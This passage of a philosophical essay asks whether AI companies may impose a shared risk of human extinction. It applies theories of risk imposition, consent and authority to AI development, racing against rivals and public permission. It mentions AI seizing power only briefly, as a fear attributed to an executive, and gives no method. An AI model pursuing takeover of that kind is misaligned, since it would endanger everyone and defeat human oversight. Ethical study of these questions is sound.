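These estimates don't all measure the same thing. A catastrophe could fall short of human extinction, and the periods covered range from ten years to a hundred. The estimates also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99 percent as the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton himself says that anyone who offers a number is making "a wild guess".

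Suppose one company's project has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. That is lower than most of these estimates but 20 times the risk Owen would impose on Dana.

### "Gambling with our lives"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a fuller case when he joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives this technology a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and he includes Anthropic.

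Neither man says outright that the companies violate people's rights. But gambling with a life aptly describes what A does to the sleeper in Russian roulette, and Carlsmith objects to a company having this power at all, however well it behaves.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?* quotes him from the interview as saying that a figure such as 10 percent makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He thinks the risk "forks into different paths" and is very low if the industry takes the right path and higher if it takes the wrong one. He also said that if Anthropic and others go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". He wants companies to cooperate on slowing down and to give independent evaluators permanent access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has agreed to match the commitment on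 evaluator access.

The reply about paths is a weak answer to Coxon. If the risk is 1 percent on the right path and 20 percent on the wrong one, an overall risk of 2 percent implies about a 5 percent chance of taking the wrong path, and that chance accounts for about half of the overall risk. A company can't treat its own possible bad choices as bad luck, just as a man playing Russian roulette can't excuse himself by saying that some of the risk comes from the chance that he'll load a second bullet. It can treat only other companies' choices as bad luck, so this reply depends on the one about the wrong people.

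Carlsmith similarly doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, and he thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway. The two justifications need separate treatment, because a company that builds it for the benefits adds to everyone's danger, whereas one that stops a worse builder from getting there first may reduce it.

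### One risk shared by everyone

If eight billion people each faced an independent 2 percent risk of death, about 160 million would die, and the toll would almost certainly be within 40,000 of that number. If they instead shared a single 2 percent risk, the expected toll would be the same, but there would be a 98 percent chance that nobody died and a 2 percent chance that everybody did.

This is a simplification, because AI could also cause smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey in which the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Unlike extinction, such an event would have particular victims, and most of the people who benefited from AI would survive it, much as with traffic deaths.

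The deaths would also be a side effect. Owen needs Dana to be in danger, but an AI company's project would go better if no system could hurt us.

Finally, other informed people dispute the 2 percent credence. Owen's 1 in 1,000 matched his evidence by stipulation, whereas people who have read much of the same research on AI give estimates of the chance of catastrophe that differ by a factor of thousands.

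### Building for the benefits

Suppose the company wants to cure diseases and make people richer, and there is no rival. Everyone bears the same risk, but some people stand to gain more than others. Imagine a woman with an illness that will probably kill her within ten years unless the system finds a cure. A 2 percent risk is well worth taking for her, but it may be far too high for a healthy man of twenty, and her gain doesn't compensate him. So the separateness of persons still applies, even though everyone bears the risk.

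On the ex ante view, however, her complaint against going without the system is much stronger than anyone's complaint about a 2 percent risk. If we compare complaints one at a time, the company could put eight billion people at risk for the sake of one patient, which hardly anyone could accept. Francis's view does better because it adds up the small complaints, so the company would have to expect its cures to prevent more than 160 million deaths. Even then, it may be fairer to compare building the system now with building it somewhat later. Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years to improve safety would probably serve people better even if they cared only about themselves.

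Steuwer's distinction between the doomed and the luckless raises a further difficulty. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If that is true, building the system dooms everybody, and if something close to the opposite is true, building it endangers nobody. The 2 percent would then measure the company's ignorance, like the 1 in 1,000 probability that Dana has a fatal allergy, and each of us would have either a full complaint or none.

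Inviolability supports a less definite conclusion. Kamm's worry about subordination doesn't arise, since the company wouldn't be using anyone's death or danger. Her Principle of Permissible Harm still wouldn't permit the deaths, because it allows harm only as an effect or an aspect of the greater good. Extinction would come from the AI system, not from the cures, and would leave nobody to benefit from them. But a pedestrian's death also comes from the car, not from the driver's reaching his destination. Applied to every chance of death, the principle would forbid driving, so we can't use it to decide how much a 2 percent chance matters.

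The agent-focused rationale is weak if it rests on intention, because the company's plan doesn't aim at harm. It is stronger if it rests on Smith's idea of normality. Carlsmith describes the best available plan as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the safety problem for us. If he is right, extinction wouldn't need much special explanation, since we would just have been unlucky. The normic risk would be high, and on Smith's view the company would infringe everyone's right even if the probability were far below 2 percent. If LeCun is right, extinction would need a lot of explanation, as a fatal toaster fire does. So this approach still requires experts to settle their dispute, but they would need to agree on whether extinction would call for special explanation, rather than on its probability.

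Tenenbaum's rule against endangering people allows an exception for a very significant good, and curing many diseases would surely be one. But his farmer may not cross the field in July even to bring food to people in a famine. It is hard to see why a company that imposes a 2 percent risk of death on everyone should be allowed to do more than the farmer, unless the alternative is also dangerous.

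### What a 2 percent bet reveals

Lazar infers how much an agent values a possible victim from the risk she accepts. Applied to the company, his formula gives B ≥ 0.02V, so the company values not killing an innocent person (V) at no more than 50 times the benefits of the project (B). But the formula uses the probability that an innocent person dies and doesn't count how many die, so it treats killing everyone the same as killing Bruce.

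We can extend the inference by counting each person separately. The expected toll is

0.02 × 8,000,000,000 = 160,000,000,

so by going ahead the company shows that

B ≥ 160,000,000V, or V ≤ B/160,000,000.

Axios reports that a stock market listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If a company ran this risk for $2 trillion and nothing else, it would be valuing avoiding each death at no more than $12,500. No developer describes its aims that way. If the company also counted benefits to the rest of the world, and the total was 500 times larger, the limit would rise to $6.25 million. We therefore can't condemn a company for valuing lives too low unless we know which benefits it is counting.

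Multiplying across people is also controversial. Philosophers who compare complaints one at a time refuse to do it, at least for ordinary numbers. Others would say that the sum is too low, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Disrespect may not add up as deaths do. It isn't obvious that a company that disregards eight billion people shows any one of them more contempt than Allie shows Bruce when she imposes the same risk on him.

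Suppose another developer builds the same system but sincerely believes the risk is 0.1 percent. Its expected toll is 8 million, and the limit on V is 20 times higher. On Lazar's view, this developer shows less disrespect for the same exposure, because only the agent's own sincere and sane credence reveals her attitude. This gives force to Coxon's accusation that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. On Lazar's view, they would show us less disrespect if they didn't believe this, even though we would be in just as much danger.

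This conclusion is uncomfortable for the people exposed, because the insincere and self-deceived estimates that Lazar rules out are difficult to detect. Carlsmith points out that employees who own shares lose money if their company puts safety ahead of commercial success, and he accepts that this can bias their judgement as well as tempt them. Someone can sincerely believe the risk is small partly because they would lose money if it were large.

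Oberdiek's standard deals with bias better because it looks to the evidence and requires reasonable care to find out the facts. It can't produce a number either if every number is a wild guess, but it implies that a company may not just adopt the most convenient estimate. The company has to investigate and let people without a financial interest check its work. The commitment to independent evaluators is a step towards that.

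### Forestalling a worse builder

AI developers often argue that if they held back, someone more dangerous would build the technology first. Amodei says in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*).

To test this argument, suppose a rival is certain to build a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone unless the company stops it. The company can stop the rival only by building its own system, which has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and doing so is sure to work.

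Like Owen, the company would impose a risk to stop someone else from imposing one. But Owen raises Dana's risk from zero to 1 in 1,000 to protect other people, while the company lowers everyone's risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. The expected number of deaths falls from 800 million to 160 million. Nobody's prospects get worse, so ex ante the company doesn't sacrifice anyone for anyone else.

Rapoport's story about the pilots gives some reason for caution, because the rejected plan would also have lowered every pilot's risk. Steuwer objected that it would have doomed some of them from take-off. We can look for similar victims here by supposing that it is already settled, though unknown, whether each system would be deadly, and that the two facts are independent.

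| | Rival's system would have been safe | Rival's system would have killed everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Company's system is safe | 88.2% | 9.8% |
| Company's system kills everyone | 1.8% | 0.2% |

There is a 1.8 percent chance that the company kills people who would otherwise have lived. But these are the same people it would save in the more likely case at the top right. Because the whole population shares one fate in each case, nobody dies so that someone else may live. If the risks were independent, as with eight billion separate operations, about 144 million people would die who would otherwise have lived, and about 784 million would live who would otherwise have died. A critic could then complain on behalf of the 144 million. When the risk is shared, there is no such group, so separateness provides no objection to the company, even ex post.

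Real developers can't assume all of this. Perhaps neither system has to exist. Carlsmith thinks there is a clear solution in principle, which is for countries to jointly enforce a ban on superintelligence until we know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that might postpone it for decades, and acknowledges that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule. If a company could help bring about such a ban, it should compare its 2 percent risk with the risks of the ban, not with 10 percent.

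The danger a rival poses may also be of a different kind. Amodei worries about AI seizing power, but also about autocratic states using AI for repression. Someone might reasonably prefer a 10 percent chance of living under a dictator to a 2 percent chance of dying.

A more serious problem is that every company can make the same argument. If each believes it is the most careful, each has a reason to race, and the race may raise the risk that all of them hope to lower. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure than he would like. If every company would stop as long as the others did, a company could reason that it should follow the policy it wants them all to follow. But he argues in Anthropic's favour that some competitors say they will go ahead whatever others do, and that restraint wouldn't influence them.

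### The same agent and the same victim

Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, discusses an agent who, like Kamm's repentant bomber, can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. Johnson denies that the agent may minimise her own violations. She proposes a constraint relative to the time of action as well as to the agent, which explains why the agent may not kill the one now, even to avoid killing five later.

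Some developers could face a version of her case. A company might think that if it doesn't build a fairly safe system now, it will give in to commercial pressure and build a much more dangerous one next year. If a constraint like Johnson's covers risk, it seems to forbid the company from imposing the smaller risk now to avoid imposing the larger one later.

But Johnson keeps the agent the same and changes the victims. In the company's case, the victims are the same people whether the greater danger comes from a rival or from the company's own future conduct. When death is certain, the victims are hardly ever the same, since A1 can't protect P1 from being killed by killing him. With risk, we can protect a person by endangering her. Surgeons do this every day, and a rule against imposing any risk now, whatever dangers it would avert later, would forbid most operations.

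Two patients have the same condition. Without an operation, each has a 10 percent chance of dying. The operation removes that danger but has a 2 percent chance of killing the patient. One patient is unconscious, and nobody knows what he would want. The other is awake, understands the odds and refuses. The surgeon should operate on the unconscious patient but may not operate on the one who refuses.

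The odds and the surgeon's purpose are the same for both patients. It would still be wrong to operate on the man who refuses, even though she wouldn't be sacrificing him for anybody, using his danger as a means, or undervaluing his life. Quinn's idea that my body is mine only if I have a say over what others do to it explains this well, as does Steuwer's idea that someone who interferes with another person takes over a decision that belongs to him. When a risk makes its victim safer, the constraint requires only authority or consent.

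This requirement can also hold when violating it would prevent a worse violation. Suppose a reckless surgeon is about to operate on the man who refuses, using a method with a 10 percent risk of death, and you can stop the surgeon only by operating first with your 2 percent method. If the man says he wants neither operation but would rather have yours, you may go ahead. If he says you must not touch him even so, it seems you have to respect that, although he will suffer a more dangerous violation of the same right. If there is no time to ask, you should probably do what he is most likely to prefer.

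The constraint is easy to explain here, even though breaking it would reduce the danger. Both violations would be against the same man, so he can decide between them. P1 can't decide for P2 and P3, so someone who doubts that A1 must spare P1 could still accept that you must not operate on a man who refuses.

### Whose permission would be enough?

The people an AI company exposes to risk are conscious and can object. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both a scientific consensus that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". On this view, superintelligence would need public support even if it were safe. The signatories may well object to the company's system, as the second patient objects to the operation.

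But the patient's refusal affects only his own chances. If one objector could veto the company's project, everybody else would have to face the rival's 10 percent risk. So unanimous consent is too much to require, and we need to ask who may decide for a group.

Suppose a germ in a town's reservoir has a 10 percent chance of killing all the residents, and a chemical would destroy it but has a 2 percent chance of killing them all. After a fair vote, the town council may add the chemical, even if some residents object. A chemist with the same information may not secretly add it while the council is deliberating. The odds would be the same, but he lacks the council's authority. If the germ were about to spread and he had no time to tell anyone, he probably may add it.

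An AI company is in the chemist's position, except that no government has authority over everyone at risk. A vote in one country can't authorise a risk to people in others. Carlsmith adds that in an ideal world no single government or multinational project would impose this risk either, though he is less sure that preventing it is feasible. He hadn't signed the statement on superintelligence when he discussed it, mainly because he wanted to think through what kind of public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. That question is easier to answer for a project with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, which surely needs more permission than a safe one.

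Amodei seems to accept some of this. He told CNN that he was uneasy about private companies controlling a technology that "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says it is "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for the power AI will give us. A developer might conclude that it can't wait for institutions that don't exist. The chemist could reasonably think this if the germ were already spreading. But the developers have had years to put the choice to the public, and a company that appeals to an emergency should also do what it can to end the emergency by other means.

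### If catastrophe never comes, and if it does

If the catastrophe never comes, our right to life is intact, and nobody has suffered the wrong that a murdered person suffers, or even a small fraction of it. Rowe argues that an imposed risk is not in itself a harm, whether risk is understood subjectively or objectively, and if he's right, the exposure alone hasn't harmed us. But because the danger is public knowledge, some people may have suffered in other ways. Someone who lies awake worrying about extinction, or decides not to have children because of it, has lost something even if the system turns out to be safe.

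Survivors can object that the company risked their lives without their permission. If it did so for profit, or for benefits that could have waited, it also showed too little regard for their lives, and at a 2 percent risk of death this is a serious wrong. If it kept a worse developer from building the AI first and had no better way to do so, they can't object that it disregarded their safety. They can object only that the decision wasn't the company's to make, as a patient could if he were cured by an operation he had refused. That may be a real grievance, but it is much less serious than being killed.

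If the catastrophe comes, the company will have killed us, and each of us will lose everything a murder victim loses. The loss is no smaller because the chance of catastrophe was only 2%. On Lazar's view, the low chance does make the wrong less grave than a killing the company knew would happen, because the company showed less disrespect, and the lack of any intention to kill makes it more like manslaughter than murder. But the company would have wronged every living person in this way.

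If the company forestalled a rival, it could say in its defence that it had given each victim better odds than she would otherwise have had. On the assumptions behind the table, there would be a 10 percent chance that the rival's system would have killed her anyway. If a legitimate authority had agreed to the risk, this defence might be enough. The deaths would then be a terrible misfortune, but the company would have wronged nobody, just as a surgeon wrongs nobody when a patient accepts the odds of an operation and dies. Without that agreement, the company would have killed people by imposing a risk it had no right to impose.

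McCarthy's account of ordinary risks doesn't help the company. A driver can carry insurance and commit himself to compensating anyone he hits, but a company can't commit itself to compensating people for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. So before taking this chance, the company has to give people whatever it owes them for it, including a say in whether to take it.
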